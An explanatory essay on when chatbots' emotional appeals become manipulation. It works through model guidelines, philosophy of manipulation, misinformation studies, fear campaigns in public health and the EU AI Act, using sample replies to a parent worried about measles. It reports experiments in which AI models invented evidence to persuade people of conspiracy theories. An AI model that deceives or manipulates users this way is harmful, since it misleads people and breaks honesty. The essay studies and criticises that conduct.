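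"Accurate" and "relevant" match the truth and relevance conditions. Anthropic doesn't mention proportion in that sentence, but some of its other rules come close. Claude should not express more confidence than it has, but this is only part of proportion, because a chatbot can be rightly confident about the one-in-five figure and still frighten someone too much. The rule against creating false impressions through "selective emphasis" or "technically true statements" is more useful, because it would count against a warning that misled the parent about her child's risk by leaving out the chance of infection. Anthropic also forbids persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, which would cover choosing a wording because people misjudge the number in it.

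Another of Anthropic's rules resembles the example of the demon. Claude may appeal to self-interest, but not to convince someone that a claim is true. A bribe, for example, gives a person a reason to want a belief but no evidence for it. The same is true of some emotional appeals. Telling a parent that she will sleep better if she believes the vaccine is safe gives her no evidence that it is safe.

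Anthropic also considers someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell them that nothing could have been done. It can point out that what is clear in hindsight wasn't clear to them at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Some regret may fit the facts, but a kind speaker doesn't need to make it stronger.

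OpenAI's rules on manipulation are more general. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The promise doesn't define manipulation or mention emotion. OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these commitments unchanged.

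CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the new edition's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The honesty value covers the truth condition. Under human agency, OpenAI wants its models to help people make their own decisions, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports new principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act.

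A passage that Mowshowitz quotes shows how this could apply to emotion. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can mention that someone might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the person has already made the decision it predicts. Mentioning possible regret is a mild emotional appeal, which OpenAI permits as an aid to reflection. This is close to the relevance condition, but the passage doesn't limit how strong a feeling the model may evoke.

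OpenAI has also distinguished acknowledging a feeling from endorsing the belief behind it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition added examples of the model acknowledging the feelings of people who express distress or ungrounded beliefs, without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. A chatbot could respond the same way to a parent's fear of autism.

Anthropic's document therefore gives more specific guidance on emotional appeals. It states outright that they should be accurate and relevant, and its other rules imply much of the requirement that they be proportionate. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a rule against misleading emphasis doesn't guarantee that a model will tell a worried parent how likely her child is to catch measles.

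## When does an emotional appeal bypass reason?

Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by means that bypass their "rational agency", and Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation in similar terms. Whether a frightening message about measles does this depends on what "bypass" means. Philosophers use the word in at least three senses, and some philosophers think manipulators don't need to bypass anything.

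### The bypassing view

According to Moti Gorin (2014) in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dominant view in philosophy is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. By these he means the abilities to check beliefs by logic, judge options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. The view is attractive because rational persuasion engages these abilities and seems harmless or even admirable. If manipulation is usually wrong, it is natural to think that it must involve something other than rational persuasion.

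Supporters of this idea have proposed different tests. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, counts words or actions as manipulative when they fail to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". "Sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much engagement is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein now doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for deciding what the law should regulate.

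Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In another paper from the same year, they call an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

It is less clear whether Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King think manipulation bypasses reason. In their example of the intimidated patient, the doctor doesn't use rational persuasion, but the patient is aware of the doctor's influence and thinks it over. The encyclopedia entry treats their view as an account of manipulation as pressure, while Gorin lists a textbook that Beauchamp wrote with James Childress among the works that support the bypassing view.

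### Three meanings of "bypass"

In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reason if it is unconscious. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. The hidden-influence test also falls under this sense.

None of the five replies influences our parent unconsciously in this sense. She can read every word and can easily tell that the chatbot favours vaccination. However, she may not notice that A leaves out the chance of catching measles, and she can't see that B's figures are false. B also fits Alan Strudler's description of manipulation, in which the manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. If the parent knew that the chatbot had inflated the death rate, the figure would no longer move her. C doesn't fit, because people usually notice a guilt trip.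 Many people still call guilt trips manipulative, which is a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

An influence can also be conscious but work without deliberation. Gorin takes an extreme example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man called Black can control another man's choices by acting directly on that man's brain. A chatbot can't do that, but it could evoke a feeling so strong that someone acts before deliberating.

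Whether an emotional appeal bypasses reason depends on the reader as much as the message. One parent might read a warning about measles, panic and book an appointment, while another might ask how common measles is in her town. Acting quickly can also be reasonable, for example when a child has just been exposed to measles.

Finally, a person can deliberate carefully while under an influence that would work just as well if the evidence were reversed. Suppose that measles were harmless and the vaccine dangerous. An accurate chatbot would have to change the figures in A and D, and the new figures would no longer support vaccination. But one that ignored accuracy could send B unchanged.

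C is more complicated because someone who opposed vaccines could write an opposite version, asking the parent to think how she would feel if her daughter had a serious reaction that she could have prevented. Asking her to imagine guilt can support either position, and only the facts around it favour one side. The same is true of "I would be worried too" in E, which could introduce a warning about measles or about the vaccine.

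| Reply | Is the influence unconscious? | Does it work without deliberation? | Would it work equally well if the evidence were reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fear, accurate) | No, though an omission may go unnoticed | Only if the parent panics | No, if she responds to the figures |
| B (fear, inflated) | Partly, since she can't see that the figures are false | Only if she panics | Yes |
| C (guilt) | No | Only if guilt cuts her thinking short | The imagined guilt would, the facts would not |
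| D (hope) | No | Unlikely | No |
| E (empathy, then facts) | No | Unlikely | The opening sentence would, the facts would not |

Asking what would happen if the evidence were reversed is the most useful of these tests for separating A from B, but it doesn't show that B bypasses the parent's reasoning. In B, she would be less alarmed if the chatbot gave a lower death rate, so she is responding sensibly to faulty evidence. In A, her response itself may be at fault, because she might be just as frightened by "one in five hundred" as by "one in five".

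### Too strict or too loose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the view that manipulation bypasses reason faces a dilemma. If "bypass" means something like subliminal influence, the view excludes guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, because their targets can still think. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, far too much counts as manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview would count, because it is meant to make a good impression but is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

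A defender could reply that emotional appeals sometimes give reasons, as the reason-tracking view holds. But then she needs a way to tell which appeals do, and that is very nearly the question that bypassing was supposed to answer. She could use truth, relevance and proportion to tell them apart, but then she would hardly need the word "bypass".

Gorin also argues against the view, using cases in which someone manipulates people who are thinking clearly. In one, a candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan relies on the voters reasoning from what he says to the conclusion that he is like them, so he hasn't bypassed their ability to reason.

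Perhaps the manipulator has subverted reason instead of bypassing it. Gorin accepts that some manipulators interfere with people's reasoning, and he gives a fear appeal as an example. Officials who want more power frighten the public through a friendly press, then propose a law that promises security. Gorin says frightened people are likely to give too much weight to safety and so judge the law badly.

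But other manipulators don't interfere with a person's reasoning and only exploit a bias that the person already has. Gorin imagines a doctor whose 90-year-old patient wants a treatment that he considers futile and has already decided not to give her. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Exploiting a bias doesn't always make someone reason worse, either. A doctor could use the same method to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that the patient favours on reflection but finds hard while depressed.

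In one of Gorin's examples, which involves no bias, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. He gave you only good reasons, and you were right to believe what he said, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along. By the same argument, reply D could be manipulative if a company's chatbot gave parents accurate vaccine figures only so that they would later trust its recommendation of the company's useless supplements.

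This example is less of a problem for Susser and colleagues, who can say that the liar's influence was manipulative because he hid its purpose. Others may doubt that he manipulated anyone, and say that he gave honest advice for a dishonest reason. But the example shows that engaging someone's reason isn't enough to clear a speaker of suspected manipulation.

Some philosophers link manipulation to reason without claiming that it bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator uses people's rational capacities against them, intending them to do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility describes B well if the chatbot or its developer meant to mislead, because the parent has good reason to vaccinate her child but is persuaded by a false death rate.

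### Faulty states of mind

Robert Noggle holds that manipulators try to make people's mental states fall short of certain ideals, so his account doesn't depend on whether a feeling bypasses reason. In his 1996 version, a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something less relevant to the choice. B gives the parent a false belief and too much fear. A could also count as manipulation if a speaker used it to keep her thinking about hospitals so that she would overlook how unlikely infection was.

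Philosophers disagree about whose ideals matter. Noggle held in 1996 that they are the speaker's own. On that view, someone who confused deaths with pneumonia cases and sent B in good faith wouldn't be manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna thinks the mental state must actually be faulty. His view is easier to apply to a chatbot, because we can check a death rate without first working out what the chatbot believes.

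Nagging is hard for this account to explain. A teenager who asks for a phone every day can get her parents to give in without causing them to have a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that giving in is itself a mistake, because the parents act against their own better judgement. That may be true of worn-out parents, but some people give in because they sensibly decide that peace is worth buying a phone.

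Another of Gorin's objections matters more for health advice. He says Noggle overlooks cases where a manipulator wants people to do what the manipulator believes is right, as a chatbot promoting vaccines might. Noggle could reply that the fear can be excessive even when the action it leads to is right.

### Pressure and playing on weakness

Marcia Baron, another philosopher, starts with the character of the person doing the influencing. In a 2003 paper, she treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, that of going too far in how, when and for what ends one tries to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak up, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. So a chatbot could also be at fault for giving no advice to a parent whose child had just been exposed to measles.

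Baron counts some kinds of pressure as manipulation, which helps with cases such as nagging that involve no trick. It is less clear that C applies pressure. In C, the chatbot predicts how the parent would feel if a baby fell ill, and if the prediction is right, the chatbot hasn't created that bad feeling. If the chatbot said it would be disappointed in her, it would be adding an unpleasant consequence of its own, much like Faden, Beauchamp and King's doctor.

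Under an older definition by Joel Rudinow (1978), people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. If a chatbot had learned from earlier conversations that this parent feels guilty easily, and chose C for that reason, it would be manipulating the parent even if every word of C were true.

Trying too hard to influence someone isn't necessarily manipulative, however. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has asked him to stop. He is trying too hard, but we wouldn't normally call him manipulative. Similarly, if a chatbot repeated D's figures after every refusal, the parent could fairly call it a nuisance without accusing it of playing on her feelings.

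### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, in that they choose a way of influencing someone without regard to whether it reveals reasons for her to think, feel or act as they want. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that counterexamples seriously undermine the views that manipulation is hidden influence or that it bypasses reason. He thinks the view that manipulation is trickery avoids those counterexamples, but he rejects it too.

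If Klenk is right, the same words can be manipulative from one speaker and not from another. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only to increase vaccination bookings. The chatbot sends message A because it gets bookings, and would have sent message B if that had got more. A second chatbot, trained to tell parents what they need to know, might also send A. Klenk's definition applies only to the first case, and perhaps to the company rather than the chatbot, since it isn't clear that a chatbot can disregard anything.

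This account describes well what worries people about systems trained to persuade, but it seems to count some innocent speakers as manipulators. A bored nurse might read an accurate vaccine leaflet aloud because her job requires it, without caring whether it helps anyone see a reason to vaccinate. Her listeners still get all the relevant reasons, so it would be strange to say she manipulated them.

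Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no definition of manipulation will work, because every definition faces cases like these. He thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary and that we recognise it by its resemblance to clear examples, which share features such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency. Anne Barnhill draws the practical lesson that, without first agreeing on a definition, we can often identify the feature of an influence that makes people complain and ask whether that feature is bad. For B, the feature is false figures, and for C it is probably the invitation to imagine guilt for something that hasn't happened and may never.

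### Relying on emotion and believing false news

Gorin's claim that frightened people give too much weight to safety is partly psychological, and experiments can test claims like it. The best-known experiments concern false news. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) first reports a survey of 409 Americans, who rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then judged the accuracy of 20 real and invented political headlines on a four-point scale. People with stronger feelings tended to believe more of the invented headlines. On average, those with the lowest scores for negative emotion rated the invented headlines 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale, while those with the highest scores rated them 1.45 points above it.

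The survey can't show that emotion caused the difference, so Martel and colleagues also ran four experiments with 3,884 participants. They told some people to judge headlines using emotion rather than reason, and others to do the reverse. In three of the experiments, a control group got neither instruction. People told to rely on emotion rated false headlines 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale, about 10% higher than the control group's 1.20. The instructions had no detectable effect on belief in true headlines, and people told to use reason did no better than the control group.

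The effect is small, and some of the evidence for it is weak. The overall test of whether the instructions changed people's ability to tell true from false headlines fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). The fourth experiment recruited 1,175 people through a different company and found essentially no effect, perhaps because fewer participants followed the instructions. Martel and colleagues also warn that the instructions were heavy-handed, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

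*Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey with 422 people in Austria, using news about COVID-19. Most of its preregistered predictions failed. People with stronger feelings beforehand were no worse at telling true from false news. The results could differ from the original survey's because the Austrians reported their feelings over the past few days rather than at that moment, and because most were well educated and left of centre. We found no independent replication of the experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion.

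The Austrian study also recorded how people felt about each news item. False items made them angrier than true ones, and their comments on the false items often included words such as "nonsense" and "fake". Many seem to have been angry because they had spotted the falsehood. But the more anxious people felt about a false item, the more accurate they thought it was. This doesn't show that anxiety made them gullible, because someone who believes an alarming story has a reason to be anxious.

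In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news* (2022), Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues asked 998 Americans which emotions each headline evoked and whether they thought it was true. When people felt an emotion, they were more likely to believe both true and false headlines, and slightly worse at telling them apart. Anger was again an exception, since people who felt angry at headlines that went against their politics were better at judging whether those headlines were true.

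If emotion prevents people from thinking clearly, calming them down should help. Bago and colleagues tested this in three further experiments by asking people to suppress their emotions or to reinterpret the news in unemotional terms. Suppression appeared to help in the first experiment, but the next two did not confirm this. These results count against a simple version of the bypassing view, but not decisively, because people may be bad at controlling their feelings on request.

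### From headlines to emotional appeals

These results are a reason to be careful with induced feelings. If a frightened parent judges a claim by how it feels, she may be slightly more likely to accept a false one. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotion-based arguments and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information. Someone who knows nothing else about a message can reasonably treat an emotional style as a warning sign.

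But the experiments by Martel and colleagues didn't test emotional appeals, so they can't show that such appeals evade reasoning. All the groups read the same kinds of headlines, and one group had instructions to set reason aside. If people reason less when a researcher asks them to, it doesn't follow that a frightening fact has the same effect. The surveys of mood have a similar limitation. A person who was nervous before she saw a headline isn't responding to anything in it, whereas the parent who reads A fears the disease that the figures describe.

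Even the people who relied on emotion still distinguished true headlines from false ones, rating the true ones 1.21 points higher, compared with about 1.31 points in the control group. If emotion had bypassed their judgement altogether, this gap should have disappeared, but it shrank by less than a tenth.

Emotions also affect reasoning in too many different ways to support a general claim that they bypass it. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment by Galen Bodenhausen and others in which angry people relied more on superficial cues when judging a persuasive message, while sad people relied on them less. They also cite research suggesting that anxiety can improve how people look for information. For example, a parent whose fear leads her to ask how many children in her state have measles is reasoning more than she was before.

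The experiments are more relevant to the difference between A and B. Relying on emotion didn't make people doubt true headlines, but it made false ones a little more believable. If this carries over to health advice, frightening a parent won't make her doubt A's accurate figures, but it could make her less likely to question B's. Checking the numbers therefore matters more than usual when a chatbot evokes fear.

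## Does a true conclusion or a healthy result excuse the method?

If we judge influence only by its result, we can't object to reply B, because it protects the child as well as reply A does. Most people would still object to its false figures. But outcomes might matter in a more limited way. Perhaps influence counts as manipulation only if it goes against someone's interests, or perhaps a true conclusion or a healthy result can excuse a method that would otherwise be wrong.

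### Must manipulation go against the person's interests?

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, tries to include the manipulated person's interests in the definition of manipulation. She starts from Noggle's view that manipulators make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, but thinks this view covers too much. In one of her invented cases, an adviser persuades a president to start a war by telling him that looking tough will get him re-elected. The adviser encourages the president to be much more self-interested than he should be, but Barnhill thinks this is only giving information and advice, not manipulation.

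Barnhill argues that influence can be manipulation even when it serves the person's interests. Her example is a stubborn hospital patient who won't take heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes the medicine.

Her final definition is therefore, roughly, that manipulators make someone fall short of an ideal in a way that *typically* goes against that person's interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. The nurse still counts as manipulating the patient, even though it helped him, because letting a flirtatious stranger decide what we swallow is usually a bad idea. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a later version of her account as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's interests. If that meant actual harm, rather than influence that typically goes against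 the target's interests, the nurse wouldn't be manipulating anyone.

Barnhill also distinguishes motives that people have under control from "hot" emotions that they don't. To her, stirring up a hot emotion seems manipulative because people who have lost control tend to act against their interests. By this reasoning, a chatbot that makes a parent panic is more suspect than one that leaves a parent steadily worried, even if both parents go to the clinic.

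A good result doesn't settle whether an appeal to guilt is manipulative, either. Barnhill imagines a father who thinks his daughter should save her money instead of going to Brazil, and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. In a second case, the daughter has embezzled money, and he keeps telling her that she did wrong and should return it. She feels very guilty both times and does what he wants. Barnhill counts only the first case as manipulation, because there the father himself thinks the guilt he is causing is unwarranted. Reply C would have to pass the same test, even if it protected many babies.

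(B is an odd case for her. She doesn't count simple lying as manipulation, so if the chatbot inflated the death rate on purpose, she would call it a liar instead. The parent is no better off for that.)

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby would rather drop the word "manipulation". In *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), she calls everything between argument and coercion "nonargumentative influence", and says some of it bypasses people's reasoning and some works against it. She thinks whether a doctor or health agency may use such influence depends on how it affects the person's autonomy and on that person's relationship with the doctor or agency, not on which label fits. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets are one of her test cases.

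Her questions apply well to chatbots. A vivid warning may help a smoker act on his own wish to quit, or it may push him towards something he has considered and rejected. A parent may reasonably expect more from a chatbot that a clinic provides than from one that a supplement company runs. Knowing that the advice was good doesn't answer either question.

### Frightening people for their own good

Public health officials have argued for decades about whether a healthy result excuses the method. *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, a paper from within the field, concedes that "our ultimate goal is to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors" and asks for ethical guidelines on how to do it. Many others in public health would reject the word "manipulate."

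Public health opinion on fear appeals has changed more than once. *The Two Faces of Fear* (Fairchild, Bayer and colleagues, 2018) reports that from the 1950s to the 1970s, experts believed frightening people would almost always backfire. Tobacco campaigners turned to fear when information alone achieved too little. During the AIDS epidemic, human rights advocates resisted it, arguing that fear never worked because it always stigmatised people (Fairchild and Bayer, 2019, *Fairchild and Bayer Respond*). That made the ethical question easy, since nobody needs to defend a method that fails, but the pooled experiments on fear appeals have since made the argument hard to maintain.

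In an article quoted by BioEdge, Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild defend some fear campaigns, arguing that fear can make people more autonomous, but they rule out deception and exaggeration. A smoker may know that cigarettes cause cancer but have no idea what throat cancer is like, and it is hard to see how staying ignorant makes his choice freer. Chapman (2018) similarly argues in *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns* that people who don't live with pain, disfigurement or immobility often fail to appreciate how bad they are, though nobody disputes that they are worth avoiding.

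The critics worry less about whether fear is accurate than about who bears it. Guttman and Salmon (2004), in *Guilt, Fear, Stigma and Knowledge Gaps*, include blame and stigma among their concerns. A campaign that tells people their habits cause disease also tells those already ill that they brought it on themselves. Hastings and colleagues (2004) warn of lasting anxiety among the people most at risk, and a widening gap between richer people, who tend to respond to such campaigns, and poorer people, who tend not to. They add that most of the favourable evidence comes from laboratories, where participants have to look at the message.

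Clinical Correlations' *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* describes a duty-based view that causing anxiety and distress is wrong, however much society benefits. This seems too strict. Doctors cause distress when they deliver a bad diagnosis, but we would blame them for withholding it.

The American campaign *Tips From Former Smokers* shows what the two sides are weighing. For three months in 2012, it ran adverts in which real people described living with the results of smoking, such as a stroke or the loss of a voice box. Tim McAfee and colleagues (2013) interviewed the same smokers before and after. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, which the researchers estimated meant 1.64 million extra attempts nationwide. Most attempts to quit fail, but the CDC expected more than 100,000 people to stop for good. The study had no comparison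 group of smokers whom the campaign hadn't reached, so something else may explain part of the rise.

If those figures are even roughly right, the campaign prevented a great deal of suffering, and a defender can fairly ask how much distress would outweigh that. But quit attempts measure only the benefit, not the harm to the smoker who tried, failed and now feels worse, or to the cancer patient whose neighbours think she deserved it. Anyone who wants to justify a campaign by its outcome has to count those harms too. The campaign's success also doesn't justify exaggeration, because its adverts used true stories.

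Loss of trust is another outcome, and it can count against appeals to fear even when they are accurate. Fairchild and Bayer (2021), in *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep*, advised against frightening Americans about COVID-19. They thought people in such a divided country might dismiss even an ethically warranted use of fear as more political manipulation, and that it could further erode trust in health officials. The risk to trust is greater with B, because a parent who discovers that the chatbot inflated the death rate has good reason to doubt everything else it told her, including that the vaccine is safe.

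### What EU law prohibits

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether manipulation is illegal depends in part on its outcome. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for a practice to be illegal under Article 5(1)(a). First, someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques aim at, or result in, a serious loss of people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Fourth, that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission issued the guidelines in February 2025, and they are not binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out.

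The prohibition does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission says such persuasion may appeal to both "reason and emotions", provided that it is transparent, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. This standard is close to the reason-tracking view, and a truthful vaccine appeal should meet it.

| Condition | A (fear, accurate risks) | B (fear, inflated risks) |
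|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not | Yes if the inflation is deliberate, arguable if it is an error |
| It seriously impairs an informed decision and changes it | Unlikely | Possibly |
| The decision is likely to cause significant harm | No | Not normally |

A isn't entirely safe on the second condition, because it leaves out the child's chance of catching measles. In a passage on consumer law, the Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. As for B, the Commission is fairly lenient towards chatbots that state falsehoods by accident, but less so when they give advice on sensitive subjects such as health.

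Neither point is likely to matter, because neither reply meets the fourth condition. The parent decides to give her child a recommended vaccine whose serious side effects are rare. B could be illegal in unusual cases, for example if it frightened her into vaccinating a child whose immune system is too weak for a live vaccine. If another chatbot exaggerated the vaccine's risks as much as B exaggerates those of measles, and a parent refused the vaccine during an outbreak, that chatbot could meet all four conditions even though it used the same technique.

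The Commission's own, more extreme example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Some users suffer discomfort and stress as they quit, but the Commission considers this unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term health benefit, so it concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. The healthy result therefore keeps the chatbot outside the ban, even though subliminal influence is the clearest kind of bypassing.

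This doesn't mean the Commission approves of such a chatbot. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants regulators to read the prohibitions narrowly for that reason. Keeping penalties that large for serious harm is sensible. Other EU laws still apply, and consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so a company that used false death rates to sell vaccinations could be liable under it.

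Harm is also hard to spot when it builds up slowly. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a therapeutic chatbot could worsen someone's mental state over months of conversations that each look insignificant, and that the Act is unlikely to prevent this. He is writing about chatbots that reinforce low moods, but a health chatbot that frightened the same anxious person every day would raise a similar problem, because no single message would look harmful enough to prohibit.

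### Do good aims produce good methods?

A defender of B could argue that we needn't worry much about methods as long as chatbots have good aims, because truth is easier to argue for and so a persuasive method will mostly help people who are right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

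The set-up was much like that of the 2024 debunking experiment, with the same 0–100 belief scale. This time, participants described a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it, with otherwise identical instructions. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The researchers told both models that they could invent evidence. In the third experiment, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

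| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it, and the small differences were not significant. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which kind of AI they had talked to. In both experiments, they rated the AI promoting the theory as less adversarial and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because it agreed with their suspicions. In the first, their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. So our parent can't judge much about a chatbot's intentions from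 how the conversation feels.

The column for arguing against the theories is an equal problem for anyone defending B. Those chatbots were used for a good purpose, but they still made false claims when allowed to invent evidence, more than one in ten of them in the first experiment. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since the AI corrected beliefs about as well when Costello and colleagues required accuracy, with no significant loss. If this also holds for vaccine advice, B's inflated figures may be unnecessary as well as dishonest, though nobody has tested A against B.

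The accuracy instruction weakened the case for the conspiracy theories much more, cutting its persuasive effect by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. The instruction is a rule about method, and it separated good influence from bad better than the aims did, though not completely. The AI could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is also the worry about A.

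Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, which used newer models, hearing the case against their theory made people much less willing to post in support of it, while hearing the case for it had little effect. One of those models, GPT-5.2, mostly wouldn't promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers told it to argue for them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

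The experiments varied the direction of the argument rather than its emotion, and they measured belief straight after conversations that typically lasted under ten minutes. We can't conclude from them that fear or guilt works equally well for true and false claims. But because arguments don't reliably work better for true claims, it is risky to assume that emotional appeals do.

A simpler problem with relying on aims is that almost everyone thinks theirs are good. Someone who sincerely believes that vaccines harm children also believes that frightening parents will save lives. A rule that allows exaggeration in a good cause gives her the same permission it gives the CDC. Limiting that permission to people who are actually right doesn't help, because she thinks she is one of them. A rule against false figures is easier to follow, because she can check a figure without first settling the whole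 argument about vaccines.

### When the user asks to be frightened

Suppose a smoker tells a chatbot that he has tried everything and wants it to scare him into quitting. If it then describes emphysema in unpleasant detail, several of the usual objections are much weaker, because he knows what the chatbot is trying to do, the goal is his own, and he asked for the pressure. The parent in the earlier example did not ask for pressure when she asked whether she should wait.

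The European Commission also considers consent. It says an AI system that teaches a language by subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if users are told about the techniques and freely choose to use it. Subliminal techniques in medical treatment can also be lawful if they meet medical standards and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents.

Guttman and Salmon raise the problem of informed consent because a mass campaign reaches people who never agreed to it. A chatbot has an advantage over a billboard because it can first ask the smoker or the parent whether they want the blunt version.

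The smoker's request for fear still doesn't excuse false figures, because the AI can frighten him without them. Even if he says "exaggerate if you have to", he won't know which numbers to discount, and he may later rely on one of them when deciding whether a cough needs a scan. Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that some of the information might be inaccurate, but they still gave everyone assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory a second conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, these participants' belief in the theory after the correction was nearly six points lower than at the start.

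The smoker also agreed to a particular kind of pressure for a particular purpose. If the chatbot pressures him about his drinking, or tells him that his children will blame him when he dies, it has gone beyond what he asked for. It would also serve him badly to frighten him without telling him what helps people quit, since on Witte's account he might then deal with the fear by avoiding the subject. And if the chatbot frightens him by describing smokers as disgusting, it affects how he sees other smokers, who never agreed to this.

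The hardest case is a smoker who asks a chatbot to use emotional appeals to help him quit, then tells it to stop late one evening when he wants a cigarette. He might have wanted it to ignore that instruction, as Odysseus had his crew ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. But the chatbot can't tell from one message whether he has a craving, is having a panic attack or has carefully decided that the appeals aren't working. It could ask at the outset what he wants it to do if he says stop. If it didn't ask, it should stop, because continuing would risk distress and stopping does little harm when he can ask it to start again in the morning.

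## Does it matter whether the chatbot feels what it expresses?

Some people would object to Reply E's opening words, "I would be worried too", even if all its figures were correct, the parent had asked for advice and the result was healthy. A chatbot has no child and may have no feelings, so the sentence can sound like a small lie.

### Recognising a feeling and claiming to share it

Someone answering a worried parent can do several things that ordinary sympathy tends to mix together:

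- **Recognise the feeling:** "You sound worried."
- **Call it reasonable:** "It makes sense to worry about measles."
- **Report a feeling of one's own:** "I'm worried about her too."

"You sound worried" is a claim about the parent, and a chatbot can often judge from her message whether it is true. Whether worry makes sense depends on the facts about measles, which is the question of fit again. Only "I'm worried about her too" describes the speaker's feelings, so a speaker who feels nothing can't say it truthfully.

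Psychologists divide empathy in a similar way. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, distinguish cognitive empathy (detecting someone's feelings), emotional empathy (sharing them) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). "I care what happens to you" therefore also depends on the speaker's inner state, while "I understand" usually doesn't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts "I feel emotions" as a chatbot's claim to have an inner life, but treats "I understand what you are saying" as a figure of speech.

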